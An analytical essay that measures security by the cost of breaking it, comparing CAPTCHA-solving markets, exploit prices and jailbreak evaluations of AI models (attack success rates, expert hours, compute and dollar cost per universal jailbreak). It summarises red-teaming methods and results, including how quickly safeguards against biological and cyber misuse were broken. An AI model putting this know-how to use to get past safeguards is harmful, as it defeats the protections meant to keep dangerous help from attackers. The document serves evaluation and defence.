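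A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled the answer harmful ten times in a row. This cut the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. One attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that published rates are systematically inflated.

I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ their evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

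Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a stricter test than requiring one. An answer that the judge would call harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten such verdicts in a row. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, the gap disappeared, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout. Testers should therefore keep the judge's settings constant and publish them, but the drop doesn't show that the original figures were too high.

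### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A fixed attack applies the same disguise to every request, however the model replies. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence it faces. Franco used both, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
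|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 is easier to jailbreak than the first row alone suggests. Only 17 of the nearly 47,000 attempts in that row succeeded, but the adaptive search got a harmful answer to one request in twenty.

Part of this gap comes from how attempts are counted. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each as a separate attempt, whereas a whole adaptive search counts as one attempt, however many prompts it uses. But even if every success with a fixed disguise came on a different request, the success rates per request would be only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive search succeeded at least eight times as often against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as often against Fable 5.

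A low success rate against fixed attacks mostly means that the company has dealt with tricks it already knew about, so it has the same limitation as an antivirus test on month-old files. The adaptive search imitates an attacker who looks for a new disguise when the old one fails. Xu and colleagues found that protection against even a known attack can vary widely between models. One of their 13 attacks succeeded about 58% of the time on average, but at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% against four others.

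*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the best-scoring version of an attack fails on some requests where slightly different versions of the same attack would succeed.

Adaptive rates depend on the attacker's skill, and a better attacker might have got more out of all three models. Franco's judges saw only the answers that a quicker first scorer had flagged, so they could throw out false successes but not recover missed ones. On the other hand, Franco didn't account for the extra filters and monitoring that a company may put around its model, which would stop some of these attacks.

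The number of judges' votes needed to count an attack as successful can also change the ranking. On the two attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5.1 had a higher attack success rate than Opus 4.8, at 8.19% against 5.76%. If one vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the slightly higher rate, at 10.39% against 9.91%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many votes Franco requires.

In all, Franco got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, the model on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because the adaptive search only has to find a prompt that works on one request. An attacker who relies on it has to run a new search for each request.

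Franco also found that Fable 5 often returned nothing, replying to 56% of the attempts compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better against this attack mostly because it answered less often. This is a good defence against attackers, because an empty reply is no use to them. Whether it makes a good product depends on how often harmless users get empty replies too.

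### Useless answers and needless refusals

A judge can correctly decide that an answer is about something forbidden without knowing whether it would work. Jailbreaking sometimes makes a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes people who got past a filter by making their questions vaguer. Some of the resulting answers scored highly because they contained the terms the grading system was looking for, but they left out details needed to carry out the task. Anthropic was assessing its own defence and gives two examples, so the paper shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

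Testers can't safely find out whether instructions for a weapon work, so they can train a model to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbreak it and compare its score with the unrestricted model's. If the unrestricted model gets 80% of the problems right and the jailbroken one gets 40%, the tax, or the share of correct answers lost, is half.

A much smaller tax can matter for a long task. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct steps. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time. If jailbreaking lowers the figure to 80% per step, all ten are right only 11% of the time. An attacker who can't tell good instructions from bad ones also has to spend time and money testing them. The ASR doesn't measure the lost accuracy or the extra testing.

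The other correction is for refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Xu and colleagues point out that a defence can score well by always producing safe-looking but uninformative text. An ASR should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate, as a spam filter's detection rate should be.

Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. A company that wants to block questions about growing dangerous pathogens might also block some ordinary microbiology as a safety margin, so that the filter still catches an attacker who rewords a forbidden question to look like a related harmless one. Widening the margin lowers the attack success rate even if the filter has become no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. This can be real progress against attackers, but it also means refusing more legitimate questions from students and biologists.

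The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Almost any model will pass a test made of recipes and holiday plans. A useful test includes legitimate questions close to the forbidden subjects, to measure how far refusals extend beyond those subjects, and a sample of ordinary user requests, to estimate how many people are wrongly refused.

### From 20% to 2%

Suppose a company adds a new safeguard and the attack success rate (ASR) against its model falls from 20% to 2%. The requests, the attack and the judge stay the same, each request gets one try, and the model refuses no more harmless questions than before. This is about the strongest evidence an ASR can provide. If all the requests are equally hard, an attacker now needs an average of 50 tries per success instead of five.

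If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, an attacker needs an average of 50 tries per success instead of five. At one cent a try, the cost of a success rises from five cents to 50, which would deter hardly anyone. If the company bans the account after every try and a new account costs $20, the cost rises from $100 to $1,000. But if the requests aren't equally hard, the remaining 2% might be ones that work every time, and an attacker who wants those answers would pay no more than before.

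Attack success rate (ASR) depends on which attack is used, and attacks differ in cost. On one small Llama model, Xu and colleagues measured an ASR of 97% for one attack and 57.5% for another, but the first used about 500 times as many tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. A fall in ASR from 20% to 2% therefore can't show how attackers' costs have changed unless someone also works out what each try costs.

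## CAPTCHAs and software exploits, judged by the price of a break

Companies sell solved CAPTCHAs by the thousand, so anyone can look up the price of getting past one. The customer's software sends a picture of the puzzle and usually gets the answer within 20 seconds. In 2010 the cheapest services charged $1 per thousand answers, and people typed most of the answers.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that we should think of a CAPTCHA as a toll. The attacker has to buy one solution for each account, and the CAPTCHA works to the extent that this cuts attackers' profits, even if it looks like a complete failure at keeping spammers' software out. If a spam comment on an obscure blog earns a hundredth of a cent, a puzzle that costs a tenth of a cent to solve is enough to protect the blog, even though anyone can buy the answer.

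### The market in 2010

To measure the price of solving a CAPTCHA, the researchers bought answers from eight services for up to about four months. Every five minutes they sent all of the services the same puzzle, taken from a collection they had gathered from popular websites. They treated the most common answer as correct, and checking about a thousand puzzles by hand suggested that this rule was wrong roughly 8% of the time.

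They also signed up as workers on two of the sites where the services recruited people. This created an ethical problem, since spammers would use their answers. So they acted as paying customers, sent each puzzle back to the same service, and handed in whatever answer it returned. Finally, they interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

Seven of the eight services got 86–89% of the puzzles right, but their prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand. Speed explains some of the difference, because the $20 service was the best value for a customer who needed answers within eight seconds. Poor competition also contributed. One popular program for opening Gmail accounts in bulk was tied to a service that charged over $20 per thousand, until another developer wrote a plug-in that connected it to a $2 service.

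Wages fell much faster than the puzzles could have changed. Workers commonly got as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved in 2007, about $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and $0.50 to $0.75 in 2010. Recruiting had shifted from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The researchers confirmed part of this with a puzzle that asked workers, in 14 languages, to enter the current time. Most retyped the instruction, but of the 1,583 who gave a time, 78% were in the time zone that covers China.

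Prices fell because the services found cheaper workers, and the puzzles were no weaker than before. Spammers still benefited, because getting CAPTCHAs solved cost them less. A website that wants to know how much protection its CAPTCHA gives should therefore use the current price, whatever caused it. But that price is a poor guide to whether the people designing the puzzles are doing a good job.

Comparing prices at one service at one time avoids some of this. In December 2009 Microsoft started using a puzzle in which people pick out the cats from 12 photos of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, one of the services offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, double its usual price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary puzzles, and got fewer than half right. The new puzzle made attacks more expensive, but the service apparently didn't pay its workers double, so part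 of the increase was extra profit.

### Two break-even points

Why did anyone pay people, when software can answer puzzles almost for free? Suppose it costs $10,000 to write a solver for a new type of puzzle, and the solver is right 30% of the time. The alternative is labour at $0.50 per thousand, or $0.0005 per answer. The number of attempts before the software becomes the better deal is

$10,000 / ($0.0005 × 0.3) ≈ 67 million

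of which 20 million succeed. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve about a million puzzles a day. Even a service with every customer in the world, all wanting this one type of puzzle, would therefore need 20 days to recover its investment.

Websites could usually respond before then. News of a solver for reCAPTCHA, a widely used puzzle system, came out in mid-December 2009. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and the solver didn't work on the new ones. A site can also detect a solver because the share of correct answers drops. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time". A redesign was cheap for the website and made attackers pay their fixed cost again, so they mostly bought labour, which has only a marginal cost.

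If an average spam message earns about $0.00001 and a CAPTCHA costs $0.001, a spammer has to send 100 messages from a new email account to pay for its CAPTCHA. The spammer loses money if the provider closes the account after 50 messages, but an account that lasts for 10,000 messages earns ten cents, and the CAPTCHA costs only 1% of that. The income figure comes from one study of spam sent by other means, so the true break-even point could be quite different. Still, the price of a CAPTCHA clearly matters only if the provider closes accounts quickly.

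Stronger checks, such as sending a code to a phone, cost more and annoy people more, so the provider can rely on the CAPTCHA until an account is about to break even for the attacker and add the stronger check then. Google was already doing something similar, asking for a phone check when it saw several sign-ups from one address. Motoyama and colleagues report that Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand, and then became hard to buy at any price.

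They offer that as an anecdote, but it suggests that when a defence works really well, sellers disappear and there may be no market price left to record.

### When software caught up

Motoyama and colleagues expected software to remain a niche unless there was a technological breakthrough. That breakthrough came with AI models that can look at a picture and follow instructions about it. In May 2025, every model tested still fell well short of people, who solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test for AI agents. The gap had narrowed a lot by the end of the year. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of puzzle, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 61% on the first attempt. The models averaged over 40% on 11 of the 18 types.

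The models' average success rate was below 20% on six types of CAPTCHA, which involved tasks such as counting dice, clicking icons in the right order or placing a dot at the end of a path. The models often described the right method but then clicked in the wrong place. Those models are now a year old, so newer ones can probably solve some of these puzzles.

An AI model that can solve a CAPTCHA may not do so cheaply. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 cost less than ten cents per success on the easier types and ten to a hundred times as much on the hard ones. Even at one cent per success, a thousand would cost $10, ten times what the cheapest human service charged in 2010. Based on figures in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026), two earlier solvers that relied on paid AI models cost between $24 and $130 per thousand.

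Salman and Bicakci built something cheaper to run. A small, fast program looks at each picture in a reCAPTCHA grid, which takes it four thousandths of a second. If it is unsure, it passes the picture to a slower open-weight model. Both run on the attacker's own machine, so there is no fee per puzzle. Together they identified 85.4% of the pictures. (This is a share of single pictures in an offline test, so it can't be compared with the human services' 86–89% of whole puzzles.)

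The system's ability to adapt should worry website operators more. The fast program trains on the slow model's answers. It had never learned to recognise taxis, but after ten pictures, about as many as two puzzles supply, it recognised 96% of them. It recognised only 48% of boats, because it had just six pictures to learn from and boats look so different from one another. When the researchers altered the pictures to fool the fast program, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero. Retraining on the slow model's answers raised it to 65%. They also simulated a year in which the website changed its alterations every month, and the solver recovered each time.

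In 2010 websites could defeat CAPTCHA-solving software because each redesign cost attackers about another $10,000. If retraining a solver costs, say, $10, it becomes cheaper than paying people $0.50 per thousand correct answers after 20,000 answers instead of 20 million. A website would then have to redesign its puzzles every few hours to keep up with a busy attacker.

Commercial services have changed in the same direction. CapSolver, which sells CAPTCHA solutions, says it uses only AI, while 2Captcha and Anti-Captcha mix AI with human workers, according to its comparison. CapSolver's prices below are from its May 2026 list, as captured in xpay's *CapSolver Pricing* (2026). The prices for its two rivals are from early 2026 and come from Signal Census.

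| Puzzle or check | Service | Solved by | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a picture | CapSolver | AI | $0.40 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Anti-Captcha | People and AI | about $0.50 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | CapSolver | AI | $0.80 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | CapSolver | AI | $1.20 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 2Captcha | People and AI | $2.89 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 Enterprise | CapSolver | AI | $3.00 |

Karatas (2025), in *6 Best CAPTCHA Solving Services for Web Scraping*, found starting prices in a similar range, roughly $0.50 to $2. The highest prices of 2010 have disappeared, but the lowest have only halved. Anti-Captcha is another name for the service that charged $1 in 2010. After inflation, its price has fallen by perhaps two thirds in 16 years, much less than wages fell between 2007 and 2010. People still solve some of the CAPTCHAs. When the security company F5 tried working for 2Captcha, it earned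 about $0.40 per thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

AI hasn't pushed the price to almost nothing, perhaps partly because a solver has to do more than recognise pictures. An earlier solver also had to change internet addresses and browser cookies and imitate human mouse movements to avoid detection. Newer checks such as reCAPTCHA v3 usually show no puzzle and instead score how the visitor behaves. CapSolver charges over seven times as much to pass the business version of that check as to read text. This is probably the most useful comparison in the table for a website choosing a defence, because both prices come from the same seller on the same date, though CapSolver may also charge more because its customers will pay it.

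Human labour also limits how much a CAPTCHA can cost an attacker, who will use whichever method is cheaper. Wang and colleagues redesigned a puzzle about choosing animals so that the best models went from solving over 95% to solving none. The result is impressive against software, but their study left out attacks that use human workers, and a spammer could still pay people to solve the new puzzle. Raising the attacker's cost above today's price of labour would require a puzzle that takes people longer, and most of the people solving it would be the website's own users.

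### The toll on everyone else

If a CAPTCHA takes ten seconds to solve and the user's time is worth $10 an hour, each one costs the user nearly three cents. An attacker who buys solutions at $1 per thousand pays a tenth of a cent for each, so the user's cost is almost 30 times the attacker's.

The cat puzzle raised the attacker's cost by only a fifth of a cent per answer, although paid workers took 22 seconds longer to solve it. If ordinary users slowed down as much, each lost about six cents' worth of time, far more than the puzzle added to the attacker's cost.

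CAPTCHAs burden some users more than others. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that people often had difficulty with the puzzles, especially the audio ones. People whose first language wasn't English were generally slower, and less accurate on puzzles that relied on English. The study also included a week of data from eBay, covering 14 million puzzles. If each took ten seconds, users spent about 39,000 hours on one website's puzzles that week.

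A CAPTCHA produces a false positive when a person fails it. If people solve 93.3% of puzzles, as in *Open CaptchaWorld*, about one attempt in 15 wrongly marks a person as a machine. Most of these people will try again, but some will go to another site. A website could make the price of a solution much higher by making its puzzles miserable for everyone, so that price should be reported with a measure of lost users.

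### Putting a price on breaking software

An *exploit* is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability in software. It is a *zero-day* if the software's maker doesn't know about the vulnerability and so hasn't been able to fix it. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a program's security by its *cost to break*, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He wanted customers to be able to compare products, so that makers would have a reason to compete on security.

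Schechter proposed using rewards to measure a program's cost to break. Suppose a company offers $50,000 for a vulnerability in a competitor's program, with a working exploit, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same thing, so the competitor's program costs at most $50,000 to break. For its own program, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. If they stop at a reward of $80,000, apparently nobody can find another for less. The company can now advertise that its program is harder to break. To avoid overpaying, it can start with a small reward and raise it gradually. A tester who waits for a bigger reward risks somebody else reporting the vulnerability first.

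When vulnerabilities don't run out, the scheme lets a company learn its cost to break fairly quickly, but buying bugs doesn't raise that cost much. In Anderson's hypothetical program with a million bugs, a tester finds one about every thousand hours. If testers charge $100 an hour, a bug costs about $100,000 to find, so nobody looks for a reward of $90,000, but reports keep coming at $150,000. After paying for a thousand of them, the company has spent $150 million and raised the cost of finding the next bug to about $100,100. To raise it much more, the company would have to change how it writes the software.

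This assumes that capable people know about the reward and would rather claim it than do something else. If they don't, an unclaimed reward is only weak evidence that the system is hard to break. Ozment later redesigned the scheme as an auction and described some fundamental problems with the concept.

An exploit's price also means something different from a CAPTCHA's, because a CAPTCHA answer works only once, while an exploit can be reused. Schechter notes that a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, but not if the thief can use the same attack ten times or more. A million-dollar exploit that works on a million computers costs only a dollar per victim. In the profit formula, the CAPTCHA's price is therefore a marginal cost and the exploit's price is a fixed cost.

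### What buyers offer for an exploit

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Some publish the most they will pay. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* gives the figures for Zerodium and Crowdfense, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) gives the one for Operation Zero, and *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) gives the one for Apple's reward programme.

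| Year | Buyer | Target | Top price offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2025 | Apple | Apple devices | $2 million |

Phones probably became harder to break between 2015 and 2023, but the 20-fold rise in listed prices doesn't show that they became 20 times harder. SecurityWeek explains that because of better defences, attackers can seldom do much with a single vulnerability in a modern phone and need a chain of several. But Operation Zero attributed its price increase to high demand, and its head said that rivals were probably paying more than their old price lists showed. If so, part of the 20-fold rise comes from comparing a new list with outdated ones.

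The lists also don't show that anyone was paid $20 million, since a broker can get publicity from a top price it never pays. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence for famous prices and treats a broker's list as only an offer. One of the better-supported figures is the $900,000 that a company called Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino.

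Prices on criminal forums have the same weakness, because they are asking prices. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of such listings from January to October 2026 by the security company BI.ZONE. Exploits for Microsoft products made up 32% of the offers, and those for the website software WordPress made up 15%. This may only reflect how widely the products are used, since more users means more potential victims. The sellers' claims about what their exploits could do were not independently confirmed.

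Even a confirmed sale price would be hard to interpret. Ellis argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price. Its value is what the lasting access is worth to a particular buyer, minus the costs of finding the vulnerability, combining it with others, keeping it working and risking exposure. A better defence raises some of those costs, but a war or a new government customer can also raise the price.

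Good defence can even lower the price of an exploit. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits and made the brokers' business riskier. Suppose a buyer pays $2 million for an exploit that lasts 20 months, or $100,000 per month of access. If the maker then starts fixing vulnerabilities sooner and exploits last only five months, the buyer might pay only $1 million for one. The price has halved, but a month of access now costs $200,000, twice as much. Anyone who followed only the price would wrongly conclude that the defender had lost ground.

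Secrecy also makes exploit prices harder to interpret. The buyer of a CAPTCHA answer finds out in seconds whether it works, but a buyer of exploits generally can't inspect one before paying. An exploit's value also depends on nobody else having it, and the seller might sell it twice or somebody else might find the same vulnerability the next day. The price therefore includes a guess about how long the secret will last.

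### What AI does to the price

AI models have made that guess much harder. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for an exploit that the software's maker doesn't know about, but that somebody will probably find soon because AI models are searching the software so heavily. The exploit still works and has value, but buyers must assume it will expire early, and they may end up with several copies of the same exploit.

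The cost of searching for vulnerabilities has fallen very quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test with a real, critical vulnerability in Chrome's JavaScript engine. At first the best available model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Later a model found it for $43, and two months after that another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding bugs, so it has an interest in the result. It also chose code that it knew contained a bug. A real attacker has to pay for all the searches that find nothing, and then turn the bug into a working exploit.

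In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda discusses a bug that people had missed for 27 years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found it in 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 altogether. Each attempt cost under $20, but if the runs produced nothing else of value, the cost per success was close to $20,000. That is still very cheap by the standards of the exploit market. Vauda expected prices in that market to fall, but found that the best exploits still commanded high prices.

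Cheaper searches should lower the price of an exploit because more people can find one, and exploits that stop working sooner should sell for even less. But defenders use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities, as Mozilla did with Firefox, and the few good exploits that survive may become more valuable. The price could rise or fall, and we couldn't tell from the price alone whether attackers or defenders had gained more.

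The rewards that Schechter wanted to use are also under strain. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026, and half of those found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Companies are also receiving many false reports. Google stopped accepting one category of reports to its open-source reward programme after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can submit (Mitchell, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs*). Schechter's method needs a standing offer to buy every vulnerability from anyone who finds one. If a company closes the offer because it can't check the reports, the reports stop for a reason unrelated to how hard the software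 is to break.

Cheap AI searches let a company estimate what it costs to break its software without relying on a market for exploits. It could give the same model the same budget to search each new release, and record the cost per confirmed vulnerability. If that cost rises, the software has become harder to break. The company would then repeat the test with the newest model, because that is closer to what an attacker will use. The software could easily improve on the first test and still be cheaper to attack than it was a year ago, because newer models can find vulnerabilities for less money.

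## Jailbreak defences, judged by what a break costs

CAPTCHA-solving services publish a price per thousand answers, but jailbreaks have no comparable price list. Researchers who want to measure the resources a jailbreak takes have to break the model themselves. Some record the expert hours they use, while others record computing or dollars.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It recorded times of ten minutes and seven hours for two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the two finished attacks worked about equally well. The subject, the standard of success and the type of attacker were therefore the same, which is not true of many comparisons of attack success rates.

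The expert broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. Real attackers face the same difference, so the measurement should include it. But if someone posted a working jailbreak for the second model on a forum, the time needed to break it could fall from seven hours to ten minutes until the company patched that jailbreak.

Two systems are a small sample, too. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. Luck alone would make the second search at least 42 times as long as the first in about one in 43 such pairs. Anyone choosing from the more than 30 systems AISI has studied could easily find such a pair. Luck probably isn't the explanation here, because the expert already knew about the public attack that broke the first model, but the exact ratio still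 doesn't mean much.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, so its developer could truthfully report either figure. That 30-fold gap is almost as wide as the gap between the two systems above. Davies also says that the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours, and that open-weight models are much easier to jailbreak.

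The longer times don't seem to be a side effect of models getting smarter. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a hard science test explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies credits deliberate investment, such as separate filters that look for harmful conversations. This supports counting hours, since they seem to rise when companies work on their defences and not merely when they release a better model.

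In a later test on cyberattacks, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the developer's report on the model's safety tests). OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the changes worked, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier safeguards.

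OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for misuse, had the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each prompt. Real attackers can't see any of this and would probably need longer, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 was no harder to break than GPT-5.5.

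Rounds like these could be a good measure of progress if OpenAI published how many hours each one took. If each fix makes the next jailbreak take longer to find, the defence is improving, even though AISI finds one in every round.

### Counting the computing

Hours are a poor way to compare a human expert with an automated attack, and counting prompts treats a cheap try and an expensive one as equal. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. When an AI model processes text, it performs roughly

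operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. The attacker's total also includes the operations of any second model that writes the prompts or judges the answers.

The researchers ran each attack on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten tries per request. For each limit on tries, they plotted the average computing spent per request against the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. They call this a *risk-compute curve* and summarise it by the average computing per request at which the attack succeeds on 50% of requests. Since the attack has succeeded on only half the requests, the computing spent per success is twice that amount.

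They compared three attacks. One puts the request into ready-made disguises, another has a second AI revise the prompt after each reply, and the third uses the model's own parameters to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. These are some of the results, in trillions of operations per request:

| Model | Ready-made disguises | AI revision | Search using parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
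| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached 50% |
| The same with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Most of the 20-fold rise in the last column for the larger Qwen2.5 model comes from its size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so every try needs about 15 times as much computing, whether or not the model is better at refusing. It did refuse somewhat more, since the attack's success rate after ten tries fell from 99% to 73%. An attacker would use the disguises instead, and the computing needed to break the model with them rose only 2.8-fold.

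The extra safety training raised the cost of the disguises by 16% and of AI revision by 43%, but it made the model more vulnerable to the parameter search, which had never reached 50% on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the search finds strings that no person would write.

The computing needed for a jailbreak also varied with the kind of harm. In the safety-trained model, the disguises needed about five times as much computing to succeed on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime, probably because safety training data contains many more examples of some harms than of others. An average over all the categories would overstate the protection against somebody who wants help with hacking.

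Measuring the computation an attack needs doesn't always add much to measuring its success rate. As one 8-billion-parameter model went through two further stages of training, the computation the disguises needed fell by about half, from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations. The attack success rate rose from 50% to 90% over the same stages, so it alone would have shown the problem.

The costs are also tiny. The slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or three minutes per request, which comes to five cents if the card rents for $1 an hour. A fivefold difference won't deter an attacker at that price, though these were small open-weight models, and breaking a leading company's product should cost far more.

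### Dollars per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* puts the cost directly in dollars. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, proposes reporting the cost per success, failed runs included. In one test a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, and a run cost $3.81 on average, so the expected cost per success was

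$3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224

The successful runs cost only $2.87 on average, because the model stops when it reaches its goal. Counting only those runs would understate the cost almost 80-fold.

On a second, longer task, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost about $40, so a success cost $965 on average. The success rate was higher than on the first task, but an attacker would have to pay four times as much for each success.

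Irregular proposed this as a measure of an AI model's skill as an attacker, whereas in a jailbreak the model is the target. The arithmetic works for both as long as the attacker can try again, each try has a known price, and a failed try has no consequence beyond that price. Irregular accepts that this last condition fails for some attackers, such as a spy agency with one chance to enter a well-guarded network. The condition can also fail for jailbreaks if the AI company reacts to failed attempts.

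If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they gave up, since a task that resists $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### From $58 to more than $14,000

FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind Timm and colleagues' tests, has priced jailbreaks of four companies' models. The researchers imagine an attacker with a tight budget who picks attacks at random from their collection. She tries each one on eight harmful requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. She then tests the survivors on about a hundred requests, and stops when she finds one that works on at least three quarters of them. Her expected cost is roughly

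price per try × attacks examined × tries per attack

The researchers then adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a smaller weakness than ten separate tricks. This gives the following prices for a universal jailbreak:

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Biological weapons | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
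| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the price was over $14,200 in every row.

FAR.AI publicised lower figures than those in the table. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for cyberattacks. By those figures cyberattacks are Grok's weakest subject, but in the table they are the most expensive to jailbreak of the four subjects with a measured price. The $24 appears to be the total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Attackers usually need only one, so the table is closer to what they would pay. The large difference may mean that many of the cyber jailbreaks were versions of the same few ideas.

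The cost also depends on the attacker's method. If she skips the quick check on eight requests, a chemical-weapons jailbreak for Grok costs $719 instead of $102, and a cyber jailbreak for Gemini costs about $6,200 instead of $581. Grok stayed the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every assumption the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any particular dollar amount.

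The prices cover what the attacker pays to use the model, but not the fixed cost of building FAR.AI's tools or the wages of anyone who knows how to use them well. Of 500 attacks that experts put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. An expert would therefore need far fewer tries, but would have to be paid or have spent years learning.

The $14,200 is a limit of the test and doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would work. The researchers converted this kind of limit into dollars. To show that a model costs at least $1 million to break in this way, they would have to test about 70 times as many attacks and see them all fail.

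Even then, FAR.AI's limit would apply only to random searches through fixed attacks. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. If an expert costs $200 an hour and needs eight hours, the break costs $1,600, about a ninth of FAR.AI's limit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had information that an outsider would lack. But as with Schechter's cost to break, only the price of the cheapest method counts.

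### Losing the account

FAR.AI's price per try is the model's ordinary usage fee. An attacker may also lose her account. Let c be the fee for a try, b the chance that a try gets the account banned, a the price of a new account and p the chance that the try succeeds. Each try costs c + b × a on average, and a success takes 1/p tries, so

cost per success = (c + b × a) / p

Suppose a jailbreak attempt costs five cents and works 1% of the time. Without bans, a success costs $5 on average. If each attempt also has a 20% chance of getting a $5 account banned, the average attempt costs $1.05 and a success costs $105. The attack success rate is 1% in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that would see no improvement.

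| Success rate per try | Chance of a ban | Price of an account | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | – | $5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | – | $50 |
| 1% | 20% | $5 | $105 |
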